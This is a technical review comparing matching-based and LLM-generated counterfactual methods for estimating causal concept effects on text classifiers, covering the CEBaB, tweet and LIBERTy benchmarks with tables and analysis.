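T5, a small text-generating network, had also learned from CEBaB's own human edits, and the prompts with examples used twelve of those edits across the four concepts. ChatGPT still reached 0.32 without examples, so imitating the workers' habits explains only a small part of the lead over matching. A larger question is whether an edited review is a good substitute for what the diner would have written if the visit had gone differently. In 2026, tests against simulated counterfactuals reversed the ranking of text generation and matching.

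### A test on tweets

CEBaB was the only benchmark of its kind, so Gat and colleagues built another from tweets about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism and Hillary Clinton. The models being explained predict whether a tweet supports, opposes or is neutral towards its subject. The target concepts are the writer's age (teenage, elderly or unknown), gender (female, male or unknown) and job (farmer, professor or unknown).

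GPT-4 rewrote 70% of the tweets to fit an assigned profile. For example, it rewrote a tweet about feminism as if a teenage girl had written it, adding "OMG, like, I totally need feminism". GPT-4 then wrote the reference counterfactuals for 500 test tweets, for instance by rewriting the girl's tweet as if she were a farmer. The researchers linked the profiles to the original stance labels so that a classifier could pick up a bias.

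They also made matching harder by drawing the candidates for each tweet only from other subjects. A tweet about feminism could match one about climate change but not another about feminism. Averaged over two classifiers, 18 concept changes, and one and ten matches, the errors were:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, no examples in the prompt | 0.39 |
| Learned space | 0.59 |
| Approx | 0.62 |
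| Ordinary encoders | 0.62 |
| Random candidate | 0.66 |
| Propensity score | 0.66 |

(The published table gives Approx an average of 0.66, but the individual scores in it average 0.62.)

Gat and colleagues read these results as confirming the findings on restaurant reviews. The order is much the same, but the learned space leads by only 0.03, and its cosine distances lie between 0.71 and 0.84, not far below the 1 expected for an estimate in an unrelated direction, so the results support the learned space only weakly. Some of the difficulty comes from the design, which forced every match to differ from the original tweet in subject, one of the four concepts in the causal graph.

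The test also favours generation. GPT-4 wrote the references and ChatGPT, a related model from the same company, wrote the estimates. If both portray a farmer by mentioning fields and tractors, ChatGPT gets a good score whether or not real farmers tweet that way.

### Speed, and a comparison with proxies

Matching had a large advantage in speed. Gat and colleagues timed how long each method took to produce an explanation from one match or text:

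| Method | One review (seconds) | 100 reviews (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned space | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Approx | 0.86 | 1.95 |
| T5 | 0.84 | 84 |
| ChatGPT, no examples in the prompt | 2.45 | 245 |

For 100 reviews, matching in the learned space was about 900 times faster than using ChatGPT and 300 times faster than using T5. Using ten matches instead of one took no measurable extra time, while generating ten texts per review with ChatGPT took 295 seconds. Approx is slower than matching in the learned space because it runs three label classifiers on each review. The absolute times date from 2023, but generating a text word by word will remain slower than looking one up. The times exclude training the encoder, which is only worthwhile if there are many reviews to explain.

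Causal proxy models are also fast at explanation time, and their accuracy on restaurant reviews looks almost identical to that of ten learned matches. No experiment compares the two side by side, because Gat and colleagues restricted theirs to methods that work for any classifier. For BERT with five star ratings, the separately published scores are:

| Method | L2 distance | Cosine distance | Norm difference |
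|---|---|---|---|
| Input proxy, sampled pairs | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Hidden-state proxy, sampled pairs | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Ten matches from the learned space | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Ten matches from Approx | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.43 |

The two studies trained their explainers on different amounts of data, because Wu and colleagues sampled pairs from the whole exclusive training set, while Gat and colleagues set half of theirs aside as candidates. The studies also used different BERT classifiers. Wu and colleagues averaged over all test pairs, whereas Gat and colleagues weighted each of the 24 concept changes equally, so rare changes count for more in their scores.

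A single match from Approx has an L2 distance of 0.81 for BERT in both the original benchmark and the 2023 study, which suggests that these differences matter little. Still, a gap of 0.03 is too small to interpret. The similar results are consistent with the idea that a proxy trained on sampled pairs mostly learns to average over matches. If so, the choice between a proxy and matching in the learned space depends on practical needs, since a proxy needs no pool once trained and the learned space needs no retraining for a new classifier.

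### Order-faithfulness and its premise

Gat and colleagues also argue for matching and generation on theoretical grounds. Someone deciding whether to deploy a hiring model may not need the exact effect of gender, but must know whether it is larger than the effect of experience. An explanation method S is *order-faithful* if, for any two concept changes, it satisfies

E[ S(change 1) ] > E[ S(change 2) ] exactly when CaCE(change 1) > CaCE(change 2)

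where E is the average over data sets that the same process could have produced.

They prove that methods using approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful. They also prove that for any data-generating process, there is a slightly modified process, with a suitable classifier, on which a given non-causal method gets the order wrong. A non-causal method here is one that uses only the texts, the classifier's outputs and the labels of the target concept, as CONEXP does.

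The proof of the first part is short because the definition of an approximate counterfactual does most of the work. It requires that

f(x̃) = f(true counterfactual text) + ε, with E[ε] = 0

The approximation may be wrong for any single review but must be right on average. The average estimated effect then equals the CaCE, so the average estimates are also in the correct order. The theorem doesn't establish that reviews found by matching, or texts written by ChatGPT, meet this condition.

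The second part relies on a hidden confounder. Gat and colleagues construct a second process that produces exactly the same observed data as the first but reverses the order of two effects. A non-causal method gives the same answer for both processes, so it must be wrong about one. In their construction, the classifier reads the hidden confounder directly, which a text classifier can't do, but they note that the confounder could instead act by altering the text.

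The same objection applies to matching. Matching uses only texts, outputs and concept labels, so a confounder that changes none of these doesn't change the matches either. The theorem avoids this problem only because approximate counterfactuals must satisfy E[ε] = 0, and matches that miss a confounder generally don't.

An invented example shows what happens when the condition fails. Suppose outdoor seating has no effect on a classifier's rating, but 80% of reviews that mention it also report good food, compared with 20% of the others. Good food adds 2 stars to the rating. Live music is unrelated to food and has a true effect of 1.0 stars. The unadjusted comparison gives outdoor seating an effect of 2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.2 stars and ranks it above live music.

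Matching on food removes the error if the labels are right. If they are wrong 10% of the time, a difference of 0.28 in the share of good food remains, as it did for service in the earlier example. Outdoor seating then has an estimated effect of 0.56 stars, which correctly ranks it below live music but still above an independent concept with a true effect of, for example, 0.5 stars. Averaging over more matches would not help, because each match has the same bias.

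Imperfect matching can still rank two concepts correctly, as long as the difference between their biases is smaller than the difference between their true effects. This requirement is much weaker than E[ε] = 0, and probably a more realistic one for an auditor to aim for. The auditor would still need some idea of how large the biases are, which the distances reported for CEBaB don't provide because they mix systematic errors with noise.

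Generated texts can also fail the condition, particularly when there are mediators. Gat and colleagues give the example of a patient who describes a bad cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste to an online doctor. The cough can cause the sore throat, so the total effect of a milder cough includes any relief it brings to the throat. They asked GPT-4 to make the cough milder and told it that this might affect the throat. In one of its two texts the throat was about as sore as before, and in the other it was less sore.

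Both texts are plausible, but the average is right only if the throat eases in GPT-4's texts as often as a milder cough would really ease it. Suppose a milder cough lowers a disease score by 0.3 directly, and by another 0.5 when it also eases the throat, which happens in 60% of real cases. The average total effect is then −0.6. If the throat eases in only 20% of GPT-4's texts, the estimate is −0.4, and generating more texts won't correct it. The researchers suggest reweighting the texts to match the real frequencies, which would require data on how often coughs and sore throats occur together.

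## Tests against simulated counterfactuals, 2026

We don't know how often a milder cough eases a sore throat, so we can't check whether a language model changes the two together at the right rate when it edits a patient's description. Toker and colleagues avoided this problem in LIBERTy, a benchmark released in January 2026, by simulating the patients. A program sets each simulated person's traits, and a language model turns them into a text. The program can later change one trait and rerun the process. On LIBERTy's texts, matching beat generated counterfactuals, the reverse of the 2023 result on restaurant reviews.

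### Rerunning the process that wrote the text

Each LIBERTy data set starts from a structured causal model, a set of equations that compute every concept from its causes and a random noise term. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o receives the resulting concept values, but not the equations, and writes a text that fits those values.

GPT-4o is set to always pick the most probable next word, so the same prompt should always give the same text. With random word choice, the story would change on every run, and nobody could separate the effect of the new story from the effect of the changed concept. But always picking the most probable word gives only one text per list of values, and the texts all sound alike. Toker and colleagues therefore add two more random elements to the prompt, a persona, which gives a few facts about the person's life, and a template, which outlines the structure of the text.

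To produce a *structural counterfactual*, the program keeps the noise terms, persona and template fixed, changes one concept, and recomputes everything that depends on that concept. GPT-4o then writes the text again from the new list.

One published example is an interview with a nurse called James. He is 43, African American and a licensed practical nurse with ten years' experience, and he works in a psychiatric department. The equation for the department is

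department = round( 0.4 + 0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + noise )

Gender is 1 for men and 0 for women, and race is 0 for African American nurses. A result of 1 means intensive care and 2 means psychiatry. A noise value of 0.8, for instance, fits the published example and gives James a score of 1.7, which rounds to psychiatry. Changing his gender to female lowers the score to 1.2, which rounds to intensive care. Gender also affects licence type and seniority, but here the changes are too small to alter the rounded values.

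Another equation computes the label that the classifiers learn to predict, which is 0 for no violence at work, 1 for verbal and 2 for physical violence:

violence = round( 0.8 + 0.5 × (gender + department) − 0.2 × (age + race + licence + years + seniority) + noise )

For James, the last bracket adds up to 3. With a noise value of 0.4, his score is 2.1, so his label is physical violence. The woman's score is 1.1, so her label is verbal violence. If she had stayed in psychiatry, her score would have been 1.6 and her label would still have been physical violence. In this case, gender changes the label only because it also changes the department.

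### Three data sets and five ways to match

| Data set | Text | The classifier predicts | Concepts | Test pairs | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | No, verbal or physical violence | 7 | 1,317 | 351 |
| Disease detection | Post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 7 | 932 | 311 |
| CV screening | Personal statement | Not recommended, potential hire or recommended | 8 | 998 | 313 |

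The graphs differ in ways that affect matching. In the disease data, the label causes the symptoms, and the only arrows between symptoms run from light sensitivity and nasal congestion to headache. In the CV data, gender and race affect the label only through education.

Toker and colleagues explained five models. They trained three of them on 1,500 texts per data set: DeBERTa (a relative of BERT), T5 and a small version of Qwen-2.5. The other two, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, received only written instructions. For generated counterfactuals, they asked another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to edit each text. They also tested the erasure method LEACE and five kinds of matching:

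- ST Match uses a general-purpose sentence encoder.
- PT Match uses DeBERTa as it was before any training on the task.
- FT Match uses DeBERTa after training to predict the label.
- Approx works on predicted concept labels, as before, but accepts one mismatch if no exact match exists.
- ConVecs, which is new, joins the predicted probabilities for all the concepts into one list and picks the candidates with the most similar lists.

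Each matching method averages three matches. Exact matches must be scarce, because the explanation methods had only 500 texts per data set to learn from, while the concepts can combine in 3,456 ways in the violence and CV data and 2,187 ways in the disease data. Many of these combinations are unlikely, however.

ConVecs uses uncertainty that Approx discards. If a personal statement leaves the applicant's background unclear, a concept classifier might assign a 55% probability to low socioeconomic status and 45% to medium. ConVecs then favors candidates whose statements are unclear in the same way.

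### Matching ahead of generation

The first two columns of numbers show averages over all five models and three data sets. The last three show the error distance for each data set.

| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness | Violence | Disease | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT Match | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| ConVecs | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Approx | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
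| ST Match | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| PT Match | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Generated counterfactuals | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| LEACE | 0.65 | 0.46 | – | 0.65 | – |

Approx had a lower error than generation in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and data set, and FT Match did in 14. The exceptions were all in CV screening. When GPT-4o screened the CVs, generation had the lowest error of any method (0.43, against 0.50 for FT Match). Generation also beat both ordinary encoders on the violence data. The results favour matching on concepts or in a label-tuned space, but they don't show that a similar text is always better than an edited one.

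LEACE's average covers only the disease data and the three trained models, which makes LEACE look slightly worse than it should. On the same data and models, generation scores 0.59, Approx 0.46 and FT Match 0.29, so LEACE still ranks last.

ConVecs beat Approx by 0.04 on the disease data, where the concept classifiers were least accurate (90%). On the other two data sets, the classifiers were 94% to 96% accurate, and the two methods were within 0.01 of each other. This fits the idea that soft labels help when the concepts are hard to classify, but the gain is small.

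Generation's order-faithfulness of 0.49 is very poor, since random guessing would put about half of the effects in the right order. The average is low partly because generation scored only 0.10 for Llama on the disease data. Noise alone would not push a score that far below 0.5, but ties might, because two equal estimates can't match a reference that ranks one above the other. Without Llama, generation averages 0.54 and Approx 0.72.

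### Ranking the concepts overall

An auditor may only want to know which concepts matter most to a classifier, and Toker and colleagues tested this too. They averaged the reference effects for each concept, ranked the concepts by size, and counted how many pairs of concepts each method put in the right order. ConceptSHAP took part in this test, but only on the three trained models. Averaging the individual scores gives:

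| Method | All five models | Three trained models |
|---|---|---|
| FT Match | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| ConVecs | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Approx | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| ST Match | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| PT Match | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Generated counterfactuals | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| ConceptSHAP | – | 0.41 |

ConceptSHAP ranked the concepts worse than chance. LEACE scored 0.62 on the disease data. FT Match's lead over ConVecs almost disappears on the trained models, so a researcher who only needs to rank concepts gains little from the label-tuned encoder.

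A method can score well on average and still make the error an auditor cares about. The three most influential concepts in GPT-4o's CV screening were work experience, education and race. Both FT Match and generation left race out of the top three. The top three were education, work experience and age under FT Match, and education, work experience and socioeconomic status under generation.

### Why the order reversed

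Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to the reference texts. In CEBaB, people edited reviews to produce the references, and language models edited them to produce the estimates. A model could therefore score well by editing as people do, even if its edits did not match what diners would have written. In LIBERTy, the references come from rerunning the process, and matches are samples from the same process. On this view, a benchmark built on human edits measures how well a method imitates human editing rather than how well it estimates causal effects.

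Imitation is a real possibility, but the two benchmarks also differ in subject, text length, number of concepts and the language model used for editing. Researchers could isolate the effect of the references by having people edit LIBERTy's texts and scoring every method against both these edits and LIBERTy's own counterfactuals. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

The results also fit poorly with part of Toker and colleagues' explanation, that generated edits fail because they reflect rough assumptions about how concepts affect each other. Generation did worst on the disease data, with an error of 0.67. If rough assumptions were the main problem, it should have done best there, because five of the seven symptoms affect no other symptom. Removing dizziness, for example, requires no other adjustment. Matching on concepts did not worsen as much on this data.

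A shared author is another possible reason. GPT-4o wrote the original texts, the references and the candidates, while Gemini wrote the edits. The estimate from an edit therefore includes the classifier's reaction to Gemini's style. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found this kind of problem when they used rewritten texts to study reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. They correct for it by rewriting twice. The second rewrite restores the original value of the concept, and the comparison is then between two rewritten texts, so the rewriter's habits largely cancel out:

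estimate = f( rewrite with the new value ) − f( second rewrite, back to the old value )

If this correction brought generation close to Approx on LIBERTy, Gemini's style would be the likely culprit. Toker and colleagues did not try it.

In all three benchmarks that compared matching with generation, the method that did better was the one whose texts were produced in the same way as the references. Generation did better on the restaurant reviews and on the tweets used by Gat and colleagues, where the references were edits of existing texts, while matching did better on LIBERTy, where GPT-4o wrote both the references and the candidates from lists of traits.

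For a real audit this partly favours matching, because real candidates do come from the same population as the texts to be explained. But LIBERTy also removes the main danger of matching. The program draws the persona and template independently of the concepts, and the label depends only on the concepts and noise. A trained classifier is therefore unlikely to respond to a nurse's hobbies, so a match with different hobbies adds almost no error. LIBERTy also has no equivalent of the diner's bad mood. Matching on the listed concepts should therefore work better on LIBERTy than on texts by real people.

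### Mediators and the editing prompt

The references let mediators change, as James's department did, while Approx and ConVecs try to hold them fixed. This difference puts the two matching methods at a disadvantage, so it can't explain why they beat generation. If we ignore the rounding in the violence equations, being male adds about 0.65 to the score in total, of which 0.5 is direct, so holding the mediators fixed misses about a quarter of the effect. In the CV equations, it misses the whole effect, because gender affects the label only through education.

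Matching on confounders alone would avoid this loss. Gender has no confounders in the graph, so averaging over any women in the pool would be enough to estimate its effect for James. None of the five methods matches on confounders alone, and the comparison doesn't include a random-match baseline, which would approximate this approach for gender.

Toker and colleagues also tried four editing prompts on the CV data with the three trained models:

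| Prompt | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Only Change | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Fix All | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Fix Confounders | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Mediators and Confounders | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The paper describes the last prompt as the best and uses it in the main comparison, but "Fix All" scores better on both measures. The name "Fix All" is also misleading, because the published prompt lists all the concepts and tells Gemini that some may need adjusting, so it does not hold them fixed. The choice of prompt makes little difference to the ranking, because Approx has an error of 0.40 on the same models and data.

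### The puzzle of the label-tuned encoder

The results for FT Match are the hardest to explain. On restaurant reviews, matching with an encoder tuned to predict star ratings did no better than picking candidates at random, as the danger of over-matching would suggest. But on LIBERTy, the same idea gave the best results.

Small true effects could in principle produce this, since estimates near zero would then be nearly right. Toker and colleagues report each model's sensitivity to each concept, which is the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities. Averaging over concepts and data sets allows a comparison with the errors:

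| Explained model | Trained on the label? | Average sensitivity | FT Match error | ConVecs error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Yes, same architecture as the encoder | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| T5 | Yes | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Qwen-2.5 | Yes | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 | No | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

Llama has the smallest effects, but FT Match does far better on DeBERTa, whose effects are larger. A rough calculation also rules out the possibility that FT Match's estimates are near zero. For such estimates, the L2 distance and the norm difference both equal the length of the reference effect, which for three classes is at least 0.61 times the sensitivity. DeBERTa's lowest sensitivity in the violence data is 0.35, for race. Even if every concept had that sensitivity and the cosine distance were zero, the mean of the three distances would be about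 (0.21 + 0.21 + 0) / 3 = 0.14. FT Match scored 0.11, so its matches must have captured real changes in the output.

Shared training explains more of FT Match's lead over ConVecs, which is 0.18 for DeBERTa but 0.04 for GPT-4o, which never saw the training labels. An encoder with the same architecture and task as the explained model probably learns many of the same features, including the same mistakes. Toker and colleagues do not report whether they trained the encoder separately from the DeBERTa classifier it helps to explain. If the two are the same network, the score of 0.16 is weak evidence of how the method would perform on a model that an auditor can't copy.

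But shared training does not fully explain FT Match's advantage, because FT Match still averages 0.39 on the other four models, against 0.46 for ConVecs. Toker and colleagues suggest that the encoder learns which features matter for the task. It might, for example, give more weight to a nurse's department than to the type of licence, whereas ConVecs weights all concepts similarly.

The encoder may have failed on restaurant reviews because of how the networks make their predictions. A standard DeBERTa classifier predicts the label from the first position in the text, while FT Match averages the representation over all positions. That average may keep information about the separate concepts as well as the predicted label. The encoder in the 2023 test was a Sentence Transformer, which normally uses the average itself, so tuning it on ratings could have removed everything except the rating. This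 is a guess, but matching on DeBERTa's first position instead of the average would be an easy way to test it.

For now, it is safest to treat the result as a reason to retest label-tuned encoders, using an architecture and training texts that the explained model does not share. The case for matching over generation doesn't depend on those encoders, since Approx and ConVecs also outperformed generation.

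### Noise in the simulated references

The reference counterfactuals are exact in the sense that the specified process produces them, but they also contain changes that no equation specifies. When James becomes a woman, the name disappears from the interview and some of the questions appear in a different order. James said he had trained as a registered nurse before choosing practical nursing, whereas the woman trained as a practical nurse from the start.

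In an example from the CV data, an applicant's socioeconomic background changes from low to medium. The new statement also adds that she has led teams and increased client engagement. A recruiter's classifier might well respond to these additions, and the benchmark counts any such response as an effect of socioeconomic background. An editor who changed only the background would get a worse score for not adding the achievements.

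Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, describe a similar problem in experiments on simulated people. In their example, a language model plays a 30-year-old man talking to a health coach. The model may start to play a serious athlete if the coach uses technical language, and a less active man if the coach speaks in general terms, so the experiment compares two different men. To detect this, they ask about traits that the experiment could not have changed, such as race, and measure how much the answers differ between the two conditions. They found such differences in several major families of language models.

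In LIBERTy, GPT-4o's associations are part of the process by definition, so a consistent link between a better background and team leadership would be a legitimate effect. It would also help matching, because the candidates would show the same link. A link that appears in one text by chance is noise. Counting how often leadership appears in each group of statements would help distinguish a consistent link from a chance one.

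Llama's results on the violence data look mostly like noise. Its sensitivity is between 0.21 and 0.23 for all seven concepts, as if any rewording moved the output by the same amount. The matching methods' order-faithfulness for Llama on this data is between 0.50 and 0.56, close to chance. Toker and colleagues attribute the language models' low sensitivity to race, gender and age to training that discourages bias. This can't fully explain Llama's results, because it responded just as weakly to the nurse's department. GPT-4o even responded more strongly to race than the simulated label did (0.72 against 0.48), although it was much less sensitive to gender and age.

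Thirteen people checked samples of the texts and found 94% of the specified concept values in them, but only 85% in the CV data. They also rated how plausible each counterfactual was as the work of the same person in a parallel world, with an average of 4.4 out of 5. These checks support the realism of the texts, but a plausible counterfactual can still contain an extra achievement. Toker and colleagues note that generating several versions of each counterfactual and averaging the classifier's outputs would reduce the noise. Each effect would then be an average, however, rather than a comparison of two fixed texts.

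### Later benchmarks and missing competitors

*CasualSynth* (2026) presents another generator built on a causal model with stored noise. It samples the two documents in a pair independently, so they share the underlying concepts but not the wording. Such pairs could serve as references for average effects, but for individual effects they would be noisier than LIBERTy's, because two tellings of the same case could differ in almost every sentence.

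Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, reuse LIBERTy's disease texts to try to map how a language model gets from the concepts it identifies in a text to its prediction. The model repeatedly rewrites a text to change one concept, and the program accepts a rewrite only if the target concept changes as intended and no more than one or two others change. Otherwise the model gets feedback and tries again, up to five times. Toker and colleagues describe no such check on Gemini's edits, so part of the generation method's poor score may come from edits that a filter would have caught. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues could have tested this by scoring their rewrites against LIBERTy's structural counterfactuals, but they did not.

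LIBERTy omits several of the strongest methods from earlier benchmarks. Toker and colleagues excluded the learned matching space of Gat and colleagues as beyond the scope of their study, and did not test causal proxy models or the S-Learner. The results therefore don't show whether FT Match would beat a trained proxy, or whether a simple regression on concept labels would do as well as ConVecs. The editing model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, dates from 2024. A newer model might remove a symptom more cleanly, but it would still have to guess how the simulated world responds to the change.
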